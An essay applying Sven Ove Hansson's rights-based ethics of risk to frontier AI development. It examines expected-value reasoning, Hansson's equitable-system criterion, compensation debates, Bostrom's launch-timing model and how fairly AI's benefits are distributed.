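# Sven Ove Hansson's ethics of risk applied to frontier AI development

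## What is the right not to be exposed to risk, and why not simply weigh risks against benefits?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, expect large benefits from it. Some researchers, including a few at those companies, think it could also lead to an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills most or all people. If they are right, the developers are putting everyone at some risk of death for the sake of the benefits. Whether they may do so is one case of a general question in moral philosophy about when a person or group may expose others to a possible harm, an act called a risk imposition.

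Sven Ove Hansson (born 1951), a Swedish philosopher and long a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, has written on this question since the 1990s, including in his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). He has also served on Swedish government boards for the control of chemical products and for spent nuclear fuel. Hansson starts from the principle that each of us has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. This right is defeasible, meaning that a stronger moral reason can override it. He developed the view with cars, factories and nuclear power in mind, so anyone who wants a verdict on frontier AI has to work it out from his principles.

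### Standard risk analysis

In ordinary speech, a risk is roughly something bad that may or may not happen. Professional risk analysts usually mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, as Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). If the measure is the number of deaths, a 1% chance of an accident that kills 200 people is a risk of two expected deaths. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007), Hansson traces this fairly recent usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on American nuclear power plants.

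The number is an expected value. Where an act has several possible outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and values v₁, v₂ and so on, its expected value is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the analyst adds up the expected harm to everyone affected, does the same for the benefits, and accepts the risk if the benefits are larger. The result does not depend on who gets the benefits and who bears the danger.

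Hansson agrees that weighing risks against benefits is a sensible way to decide many things. Suppose a region expects 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many separate accidents, random variation largely cancels out, so an authority that picks the lower expected number can be confident that about 100 fewer people will die each year.

### The gas leak

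Hansson's main test case is an emergency in a chemical factory. Gas is leaking in the machine room, and only one person there can repair the leak. If the manager sends him in, he will finish the repair but then have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The manager can instead release the gas into the open air, which keeps the repairman safe but gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying from the fumes.

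Sending the repairman gives 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas gives 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so maximising expected value requires the manager to send him in. If each neighbour's fate is independent of the others', the chance that releasing the gas kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Hansson grants that sending the repairman is a fairly safe way to keep the number of actual deaths down. But he holds that a rational person may refuse, because sending one man to a nearly certain death may be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Hansson claims only that reason alone does not compel the manager to choose the option with fewer expected deaths; he does not argue that the manager must release the gas.

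Many people will still think that fairness to one man does not justify nine extra deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with a much smaller difference, in which either one person faces a 0.9 probability of death or 100 people each face a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are now 0.9 and 1. By expected-value reasoning, the one person should still take the risk, because this avoids a tenth of an expected death. Someone who would send the repairman into the factory can reject that conclusion as long as she gives fairness some weight.

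The repairman's case is troubling because nearly all the danger falls on him. This limits how well it applies to AI, since an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once. Hansson's more general objections to summing do not depend on the danger being concentrated on one person.

### Two objections to summing

One objection to weighing total risks against total benefits is that it lets a gain for one person offset a danger to another. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population outweigh its health risks, so it passes the standard test. But the people who live next to the plant bear all of the health risk and get only a small share of the economic benefits. In this calculation, he writes, people figure only as carriers of benefit and harm, and a disadvantage to one person can always be justified by a large enough advantage to another. Clinical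 research uses a stricter standard. Reviewers ask whether the benefits to each participant in a trial outweigh the risks to that same participant, so there is precedent for refusing to pool everyone's gains and losses.

The other objection is that the seat-belt argument relies on there being many accidents, so it doesn't support a decision about a single rare event. Suppose one option carries a 0.001 probability that 50 people die, and another a 0.1 probability that one person dies. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, which favours the first option. But the choice is made only once. Most likely nobody dies either way, and the option with fewer expected deaths could still kill 50 people. Hansson sees no compelling reason to minimise expected deaths in such a case, taken by itself.

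A defender of expected value can answer that no decision stands by itself. If a regulator applies the same rule to every piece of safety equipment in cars, the errors even out across the large set of decisions, even if each one is rare or odd. Hansson accepts this, within limits. Somebody has to decide which decisions to group together, and the grouping can change the outcome. Protecting workers against radiation, for example, may get one priority among radiation problems and a different one among workplace problems. A nuclear war, or an ecological threat to human life, is also too large to average out, even if every human decision followed the rule. Hansson does not mention an AI catastrophe, but it would belong with these, because few or no people would be left to make later decisions that might turn out better and make up for the loss.

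Some reasons for maximising expected utility do not rely on the long run, and they deserve more attention than Hansson gives them in this argument. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, in one-off choices as well as repeated ones. But the theorem is weaker support for standard risk analysis than it may seem, because its utilities express only one person's preferences. By itself, it does not imply that a thousand deaths are exactly a thousand times as bad as one, or justify adding up gains and losses across different people.

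It is still an open question how bad a large disaster is compared with many small ones. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 risk that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 risk that ten people die. Each comes to one expected death, yet he thinks there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious. Advocates of precaution would put more effort into preventing the big, improbable accident, while an analyst who counts only expected deaths would treat the two risks as equal.

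### Why other moral theories also stall

If summing fails, an obvious place to look for a better rule is in the established moral theories. In *Difficulties for Moral Theories*, a chapter of his 2013 book, Hansson points out that philosophers had made few systematic attempts to apply those theories to risk. He had to work out for himself what each could offer.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, could ignore probabilities and look only at what actually happens. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge before a single very heavy transport, despite a 50% risk that it will collapse. The bridge holds, so on this view she acted rightly. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the view doesn't help an engineer who has yet to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarians can evaluate uncertain outcomes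 in other ways, so the trouble with expected utility need not be a defect of utilitarianism itself.

Rights look more promising, because a right protects one person from being used for the benefit of others. If I have a right that you not kill me, perhaps I also have a right that you do nothing that could kill me. Taken strictly, this second right would forbid you to drive in the town where I live. It would also forbid much else, since even making toast puts other people at some risk, as Smith observes in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024). Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

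In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick identified a difficulty with most people's first thought, which is to apply the right only above a certain probability. In the tradition of rights he was discussing, stealing a penny or a pin from someone violates his rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain to occur, it has no evident basis for setting a minimum probability either. Hansson concedes that a small chance of a great harm differs from a small harm, and that a theory may treat them differently. But he finds nothing within a theory of rights that could determine the threshold, which would have to come from outside the theory.

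The most common proposals for the level below which a risk of death is of no concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Hansson describes these as levels that people accept, which does not necessarily make them acceptable. Such thresholds also favour anyone who spreads a risk across many people. A one-in-a-million risk of death imposed on eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but no single person would have a complaint under such a threshold.

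Smith offers a different solution by reconsidering what a risk is. He distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on normalcy, which depends roughly on how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to occur. A toaster fire requires a malfunction, so on the second conception ordinary toast-making might not count as risky to the neighbours. This approach could preserve a fairly strict right not to be exposed to risk. It is harder to apply to a new technology, where people disagree about what normal operation looks like.

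The remaining option is contract theory, which justifies rules by the agreement of the people who live under them. It could permit a risk if everyone affected consents. If that consent must be actual, every resident can veto anyone else's driving or a neighbour's coal heating, and Hansson expects "a society of stalemates". Any one person on earth could also veto the development of frontier AI.

Some contract theorists appeal instead to the agreement people would reach if they had to choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. John Rawls thought that people would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought that they would maximise expected utility, which brings back the rule Hansson has just criticised. If people would agree only because they all use the same rule for decisions under risk, then the conclusion comes from that rule and the contract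 adds little.

### The exemption problem

Hansson traces these failures to the theories' shared assumption that we can derive the moral status of a risky act from how probable each outcome is and how good or bad it would be if it were certain. He thinks this leaves out too much, such as whether I risk my own life or yours to make my fortune, what people intended, and whether those in danger agreed. Opponents of nuclear power, he notes, often object to the act of risking a calamity, and supporters don't answer that objection by replying that the risk is small.

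Hansson therefore assumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when that right is overridden, rather than how likely a harm must be before a right against it applies. He calls this the exemption problem. His own answer requires the exposure to be part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The approach has already reached another field where an accident could kill people far away. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, sets out Hansson's right alongside the weighing of risks and benefits.

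The right not to be exposed to risk gives way each time somebody starts a car, but it is still useful, partly because it determines who has to justify the exposure. Under standard risk analysis, a company that exposes Ms Smith to a danger has to show that the risk is worth taking overall. If she has a right not to be exposed, the company has to give sufficient reasons for exposing her in particular.

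Overriding a right is different from cancelling it. A risk threshold cancels the right for any risk below the limit, so the person at risk has no claim on anyone. An overridden right still exists, even though something weightier permits the act, and whoever imposes the risk can still have duties because of it. In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (2001), Hansson and Peterson list five main kinds: compensation, communication with the people exposed, improvement, efforts to learn more about the danger, and a fitting attitude towards imposing it. They regard conscientious compliance with such duties as essential to making it acceptable to expose others to risk. In *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies* (2004), they apply the idea to companies that want to build hazardous plants near people's homes. A company with good enough reasons to build would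 still have duties to its neighbours, such as giving them honest information about the danger and continuing to reduce it.

Compensation after an AI catastrophe would mostly be impossible, because the people owed it would be dead. Developers who relied on an exemption would therefore have to meet nearly all of these duties beforehand.

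## When does Hansson allow others to expose us to risk?

In his 2004 paper, Hansson answers the exemption problem by proposing a rule, finding a case it handles badly, and revising it. He rejects four versions this way before reaching a fifth that he is prepared to defend. The problems with the first four explain why the final criterion has the parts it has.

### The five rules

Rule 1 lets anyone impose a risk if the benefit outweighs it, no matter who receives the benefit. This is standard risk analysis again, and the example of the polluting Swedish industry counts against it because the neighbours bear all of the health risk.

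Rule 2 goes to the other extreme and allows a risk only if the person exposed to it gets a benefit that outweighs it. Hansson points out that he gains nothing from strangers being free to drive in Stockholm, while their driving makes him more likely to have an accident or fall ill from air pollution. The strangers gain nothing from his driving either. Rule 2 would therefore prohibit ordinary traffic and almost all other technology.

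Most people accept the risks of traffic because the permission to impose them is mutual. You and I are both allowed to endanger each other by driving, and we are presumably both better off than if nobody drove. Rule 3 therefore also permits a risk without direct personal benefit if it belongs to a system in which several people face the same risk and the exposed person's benefits from the system outweigh the risk.

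Rule 3 lets people exchange only risks of the same kind, or, as Hansson puts it, apples for apples but not apples for pears. Suppose a factory near your home makes a product you never use, and its emissions slightly endanger your health. A distant factory emits different chemicals to make a product you do use. One of its neighbours doesn't use that product but buys the one made near you. Each of you bears a risk for the other's benefit, but the risks are different, so rule 3 does not cover the exchange. Rule 4 does, because it requires only that the risk be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

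The objection to rule 4 is that it permits a society with two unequal classes of workers, as long as both gain something. The upper class is protected and benefits greatly, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson responds that people at risk are also entitled to a fair share of the advantages. Rule 5 therefore requires a person's exposure to risk to be part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He calls this rule a preliminary proposal that needs further specification.

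The requirement of advantage is weak by itself if the alternative is life outside society. Few people would be better off without hospitals, roads and police, so nearly any arrangement would meet it, and only the requirement that the system be "equitable" can exclude the bad ones. The criterion also applies to a person's gains from the system as a whole. A factory may leave its neighbour worse off, but she has no complaint under the criterion if the rest of the system fairly compensates her.

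But being part of a fair system doesn't justify every risk within it. Road traffic may well be a fair system that benefits everyone, but people still shouldn't drive drunk. Rule 5 doesn't imply that drunk driving is permissible, because it is only one requirement that a permissible risk must meet, and there may be others.

### What the 2013 book added

The 2004 rule does not specify who makes the decisions. A well-meaning ministry could satisfy it with a system that benefits everyone and shares the gains fairly, even if it imposed that system without asking anybody. Chapter 6 of *The Ethics of Risk* has a section on "Reciprocal risk impositions" followed by one called "Justice and equal influence". The 2004 rule already covered reciprocity, through the exchange of risks, and justice, through the fair share of advantages. The book adds influence, meaning that people at risk should also have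 a say.

Hansson had moved in this direction by 2007, when he and Hélène Hermansson published a method for analysing the ethics of a risk. It distinguishes the people exposed, the people who benefit and the people who decide. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, which adapts the method to nuclear power, lists the method's questions, including to what extent the people exposed to a risk decide on it and whether they have access to all relevant information about it.

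### Gain-of-function research

In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia, applied the criterion to a global danger. Gain-of-function research makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In the most controversial experiments, published in 2012, scientists created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Supporters expected better vaccines and earlier detection of natural outbreaks. Critics feared that a strain would escape from the laboratory or that terrorists would follow the published method. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned Selgelid's analysis for the review that followed.

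To apply Hansson's criterion, Selgelid first has to identify the system that the experiments are part of. He suggests the scientific and technological enterprise as a whole, but doubts that it benefits everyone equitably, because some people gain far more from science than others. He quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo, who expects the benefits of gain-of-function research to go disproportionately to people who are better off or live in wealthier countries. A pandemic would also spread to people who could not get a vaccine.

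If these doubts are correct, a strict criterion rules out the risks of science and technology in general, including those of the ferret experiments. Selgelid thinks this forbids too much. Some inequity may be inevitable in the present world economy, and science may still benefit the vast majority enormously. He finds it plausible that a large gain in welfare can sometimes outweigh a small loss of fairness. So he proposes that overriding the right is acceptable "to the degree that" the exposure is part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of those at risk.

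A defender of Hansson can answer that "equitable" does not mean "equal", so science could pass the strict test even if some people gain more from it than others, as long as the differences are fair. This reply works for someone who benefits a lot from science but less than her neighbour. It is weak for people who get almost nothing, since their position resembles that of the lower class in Hansson's example.

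Selgelid's amendment lets us weigh the losses of a minority against the gains of the majority, which is what Hansson wanted to prevent. The version of the criterion that Selgelid quotes requires the system to work to the advantage of "the individual risk-exposed person". His replacement refers to "risk-exposed persons", and he has in mind a system that benefits most of them but not all. A more cautious amendment would let fairness vary by degree, and so allow a good deal of inequality, but still require that every exposed person gain something.

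Either amendment also needs a way to trade fairness against benefit. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman that shows the difficulty. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which comes to 40 expected deaths. For the same money, a government can do one of two things:

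| | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Policy B | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |

Policy B saves nine more lives on average, but it multiplies the risk to a million people by five. The government cannot decide between the two policies just by knowing that a policy is acceptable to the degree that it is fair and beneficial.

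Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom favour an approach that makes the trade explicit. It is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If u₁, u₂ and so on measure how well off each person is, one version ranks outcomes by

W = (u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

where γ is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much extra weight the worse off receive. As γ approaches 0, the ranking approaches that of utilitarianism. As γ grows without limit, the worst-off person gets absolute priority. With γ at one half, the formula amounts to adding square roots. Suppose one person is at 3, another is at 1, and we can raise either by one unit. Helping the better-off person gives √4 + √1 = 3, and helping the other gives √3 + √2, or about 3.15, so the unit should go to the person at 1.

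A formula like this would supply the exchange rate that Selgelid's amendment lacks. But someone still has to choose γ, which Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom acknowledge is a moral decision. The formula also still sums over people, so unless the worst off have absolute priority, enough small gains to others can in general outweigh a serious loss to one person. It therefore only partly answers that objection to rule 1.

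### Is the right too broad?

Hansson's right covers exposure to any negative impact, however unlikely, such as damage to health or property. This can seem an odd starting point, because the right must then be overridden constantly. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes a narrower right that others not expose us to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. He holds that people also have a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others.

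Steigleder accordingly separates risks to well-being from risks to freedom. A risk counts as a risk to well-being if a general permission to impose it would do too much damage to the people exposed, and as a risk to freedom if a general ban would too severely restrict the people who act. Imposing a risk to well-being requires sufficient reasons, while the agent's own freedom can justify imposing a risk to freedom.

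Hansson's best reply is that a broad right imposes little burden as long as it is defeasible, since it only requires a justification. Steigleder requires one too, and he still has to say which harms are relevant and which reasons are sufficient. The broad right also covers small risks, which is useful when many of them fall on the same person.

The two approaches differ over people who gain nothing from an activity. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, borrows the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Over his lifetime he has a one in a million chance of being hit by debris from an aeroplane. Steigleder could defend air travel by appealing to the freedom of the people who fly, if the risk to Jeb is small enough to count as a risk to freedom. Hansson has to find some benefit for Jeb. If there is none, a single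 person who has withdrawn from modern life can make flying over his farm impermissible. That comes close to giving Jeb a veto, which is Hansson's own objection to theories of actual consent.

### What counts as an equitable system?

Whether Jeb benefits depends on which system we consider. He only loses from air travel, but he may gain from the whole economy, through hospitals or customers for his crops, and then the risk may be acceptable. Hansson criticized defenders of expected value because the way they group decisions can change the outcome. The same objection applies to his own criterion, because whoever draws the boundary of the system can decide the result.

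A generous boundary especially helps people who want to do something new and dangerous, because they can cite vaccines and electricity as benefits of technology, even though we would keep both without their project. One remedy is to ask what the particular activity contributes. Selgelid reports that in the gain-of-function debate, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani want to judge experiments by their marginal benefits over safer approaches. Hansson's criterion could include such a test, though the 2004 rule does not. The test would have to apply to kinds of activity, since no single car journey is necessary for road traffic to continue.

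"Equitable" is no easier to define. Hermansson and Hansson ask whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair, and whether redistribution or compensation could make it less unfair. But *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* notes that what counts as fair depends on the moral account one adopts. The criterion is therefore incomplete, but it still rules out clear cases of unfairness. The society with a protected and an endangered class would be unfair on most accounts, so a regulator can recognise gross unfairness without a complete theory.

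Even with both terms settled, it may be hard to tell whether a system works to a given person's advantage. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, argues that we can rarely put a number on the risk from one agent's behaviour. Suppose a country's dog walkers cause an average of one serious accident per million hours of walking. The owner of a particular pit bull cannot tell from this average how dangerous his own walk is. Burri objects to theories that make the permissibility of an act depend on a number for the individual agent's risk. This is less of a problem for Hansson, because his criterion applies to whole systems, for which averages are more informative.

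For new dangers, there may be no useful average either. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work in a biosafety level 3 laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of creating a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, calculated that with his precautions the work would create a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Someone who accepts Fouchier's figure will think almost any benefit to the people exposed is enough, while someone who accepts Lipsitch and Inglesby's will want much more.

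### Responsibility and the worst off

Hansson's criterion does not take into account whether people are responsible for the risks they face, or give priority to the worst off. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom's theory does both, though they do not present this as a criticism of Hansson. They base their treatment of responsibility on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, the result of a gamble that a person could have declined, and brute luck, which she could not avoid. In their theory, a person who freely chose a risk and knew what it involved has a weaker claim to help when it turns out badly.

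Hansson's right concerns risks that come from other people's actions. A mountaineer who falls has no complaint against anyone merely because climbing is dangerous. Mixed cases, such as a worker who accepts a hazardous job, are harder. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom say that risky employment is hardly voluntary if a person needs it to survive. Hansson's criterion gives a sensible result here, and we can apply it without measuring how free the choice was. Even if everyone in the lower class of his two-class society had signed a contract, the system would still be unfair to them.

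A fair share of the advantages could mean an equal share or a larger share for people who start with less. Hansson's criterion is compatible with either, so a prioritarian can accept it and use her own view to decide what "equitable" means. But she cannot also judge a system by summing benefits and harms across people, because a system could then pass even if it left some of the people it exposed to risk worse off.

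### Must someone compensate the victims?

Whatever a system offers people while they are at risk, some of them will actually be hurt, and contractualists disagree about how much this matters. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on her own behalf, so many small benefits to different people cannot add up to outweigh one person's severe burden.

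If ten million people share Jeb's one-in-a-million risk, about ten of them will be injured. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount the injury by its improbability, so they permit air travel. Ex post contractualists consider the position of the people who will foreseeably be injured, whoever they turn out to be. Losing an arm is worse than going without flights, so on this view air travel is wrong unless the victims receive enough compensation.

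Endörfer asks how much Jeb should receive under each view. Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. An airline could pay each victim that amount, or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Either way, the airline's expected cost is $5 million and each person's expected payment is 50 cents. Someone who cares only about expected payments has no reason to prefer compensation after an injury, and would give it up for a dollar in advance. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the 50 cents was all he was owed, and counts this against the ex ante view.

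Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that everyone has a duty to aid the injured. Endörfer answers that if this duty requires as much as full compensation would, the ex post view would also permit air travel, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding less. If the duty covers only emergency care, the result is still callous.

In his 2004 rule, Hansson does not specify whether a system must actually work to a person's advantage or only be expected to. His example of driving suggests the latter, since traffic kills people every year and he could hardly permit driving if every victim had to end up better off. But he also requires that people get a fair share of the advantages, which gives him a reason to reject the 50 cents for injuries like Jeb's. A system does not share its advantages fairly if it could restore Jeb's position at little cost to anyone else but does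 not. Selgelid takes a similar view in his own framework, where uncompensated harm makes research less acceptable.

Fatal risks are harder to handle through compensation. Endörfer adopts Robert Nozick's definition, by which full compensation leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been, and no payment can do that for someone who has died. Endörfer maintains that ex post contractualism is less prohibitive than its critics assume, even where compensation is not feasible. For Hansson, a fatal risk has to be justified by what the system offers people while they are alive.

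## Would frontier AI development benefit the people it puts at risk, and share the benefits fairly?

To apply Hansson's criterion to frontier AI, we first have to decide which system to judge.

### Which system?

A single company's programme is too small a unit to count as the system in Hansson's test. It would fail, because most of the eight billion people whom its models might endanger are not its customers, employees or shareholders, so they bear a risk and get little in return. But nearly every company would fail too, including both factories in Hansson's example of exchanged risks, an exchange he allows.

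Technological society as a whole is too large, because developers could then take credit for vaccines and electricity.

The AI industry is a more useful unit to assess, if we include how people use its models and the laws, taxes and payments that spread the gains. We can then ask what the industry adds to the prospects of each person it endangers. Even this can make the developers' case look stronger than it is. An AI catastrophe would most likely come from models stronger than today's, while the benefits so far come from existing models, which people could keep using even if nobody built stronger ones. So only the benefits that require stronger models should count.

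### The case that everyone gains

The best argument that frontier AI meets the condition starts from the fact that everyone alive already faces disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if we consider only the interests of those now alive. He doesn't discuss Hansson, but this restriction suits Hansson's criterion, which also concerns what happens to particular people. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

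His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Under Bostrom's general formula, the limit is one third if the gain is only 20 years, or two thirds if life after the launch is also twice as good. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

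A defender of frontier AI can fit this argument to Hansson's criterion quite well. A cure for Alzheimer's disease could help someone who has never used a chatbot. Hansson allows exchanges between different kinds of risk, so the danger can come from software and the benefit from medicine. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that an equitable system can be required to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability, and better medicine would help do this. The developers would also die in a catastrophe, so they are not making themselves safer by endangering others.

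In surgery, the patient who takes the risk is also the one who stands to benefit. The comparison with frontier AI development holds only if AI's benefits reach the people it puts at risk.

### Launching now or waiting

Developers can also choose when to launch, and people's interests then diverge. Suppose that launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that five more years of safety work would cut this to 2%, and that success adds 20 years to every life. These figures are only illustrative. The expected remaining years of life are:

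| | Person with 40 years left | Person with 5 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 40 | 5 |
| Launch now | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 |
| Launch in five years | 5 + 0.98 × 55 = 58.9 | 5 |

In the example, the risks and each person's lifespan are known. Any catastrophe happens on launch day, and success immediately helps everyone still alive. Every year of life counts equally, and all other dangers stay constant during the wait.

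On these assumptions, waiting is better for anyone with more than five years left to live. It is worse for those who would die in the meantime, about 310 million people at the present death rate, or roughly 4% of the world's population. Launching now would give them a chance of 20 more years by putting everyone else at five times the risk.

Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose, so it treats the two groups differently. Developers who launch now impose the extra danger on the young, but developers who wait do not cause anyone's heart disease. A dying patient could object that a government which forbids the launch is also acting, and that it deprives her of treatment. Patients make the same complaint about slow drug approval, and it has some force. But it is a claim to be rescued, and people do not usually think that one person's claim to rescue entitles the rescuer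 to endanger many others.

The size of the promised benefit can reverse the answer. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a constant rate r. Where waiting makes sense at all, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With his figures, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk falls from 10% to 2% over five years, r is about 0.32 and the formula gives a risk of 7%, which the developers would reach after about 13 months. Launching today gives the average person 1,260 expected years, and waiting five years gives about 1,215. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, waiting five years would be better in the same model, giving about 56.6 expected years compared with 54 for launching today. So the case for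 haste depends heavily on the prospect of extremely long lives, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. It is then often best to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also accepts that a medical breakthrough from weaker or more specialised AI could justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

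### How much can such sums settle?

The person in the example with 40 years left either lives another 60 years or dies today, so nobody lives for the average of 54. Hansson's objection to relying on averages in one-off decisions applies fully here.

Bostrom partly allows for this. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately, and he models their caution by giving each extra year somewhat less value than the one before. When he uses a degree of caution taken from health economics, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% in the simple model to about 93%. For a 20-year gain, it falls from 33% to about 26%.

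The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that such adjustments capture what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, and people might answer differently if they thought about their own deaths. But he also points out that many people care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out. For people who do, the end of humanity is a greater loss than their own remaining years.

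Hansson also allows people to regard one huge disaster as worse than many small ones with the same expected number of deaths. Someone who holds this view will want a larger benefit before accepting any risk of an AI catastrophe.

Life-year sums are still useful for Hansson's purposes if they are calculated separately for each person. They can show that someone would lose from a policy, which counts against the policy under his criterion however much others gain. His objection to pooling applies only when we add different people's sums together.

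### Who gets the benefits?

The example assumed that success helps everyone. Suppose instead that the person with 40 years left never gets the new treatments. Launching now would leave her with 0.9 × 40 = 36 expected years, four fewer than if nobody launched. She would need at least a 22% chance of receiving the full 20-year benefit to break even, and breaking even would not give her a fair share of the benefits.

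This also weakens Bostrom's argument on behalf of the worst off, which is that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. That is plausible if they get the treatments soon, but if rich countries get them decades earlier, the poor bear the full risk at the start and many die before the benefit arrives. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves such questions outside his paper.

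The evidence on benefits so far concerns weaker models, so we can infer little from it about cures for ageing, but it does show how unevenly the gains can fall. The economist Jason Furman (November 2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when the effect of the accompanying stock market boom is included. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". A stock market boom benefits people who own shares, and most of those exposed to the risk of a catastrophe own none.

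Education is a better test, because a good tutor could help children whose families have very little. In a trial in Sierra Leone that Google DeepMind reported in June 2026, eight weeks of teacher-led use of an AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained the most. Oreopoulos and Low found only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools (*One Click Away*, August 2026). The gains were similar to those from the same teaching programme without AI, and students seldom used the tutor. At a US university, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. AI can evidently bring large benefits to a poor country, but giving students access to a tutor does not ensure that they benefit.

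Use also differs greatly between countries. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used its Claude models more than four times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, while people in Nigeria used them about a fifth as much as predicted. The figures cover one company's product and are more than a year old, but Hansson's requirement of fairness should lead us to worry about this pattern.

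Better sharing arrangements could change the answer. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues propose that AI companies commit to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for instance those above 1% of the world's economic output. Making this promise costs companies little now, which may help persuade them to sign, but people would receive nothing until a company made such profits. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that the United States tax large companies and privately held land, and pay the proceeds to all adult citizens. His fund would start sooner and reach people who never use AI, but it would exclude about 95% of the people whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

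Either scheme would better meet Hansson's criterion if it were binding, international and in place before the most dangerous launches. Haggstrom (2026) likewise thinks, in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, that a good world without human labour would require major redistribution, arranged well in advance. Once a few companies or governments control most of the wealth, the rest of the world will have little power to make them share it.

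### Do developers and the public exchange risks?

Drivers put one another at roughly equal risk. In AI, by contrast, Haggstrom describes a few thousand developers in Northern California putting eight billion people at risk. Most of those people cannot put the developers at comparable risk.

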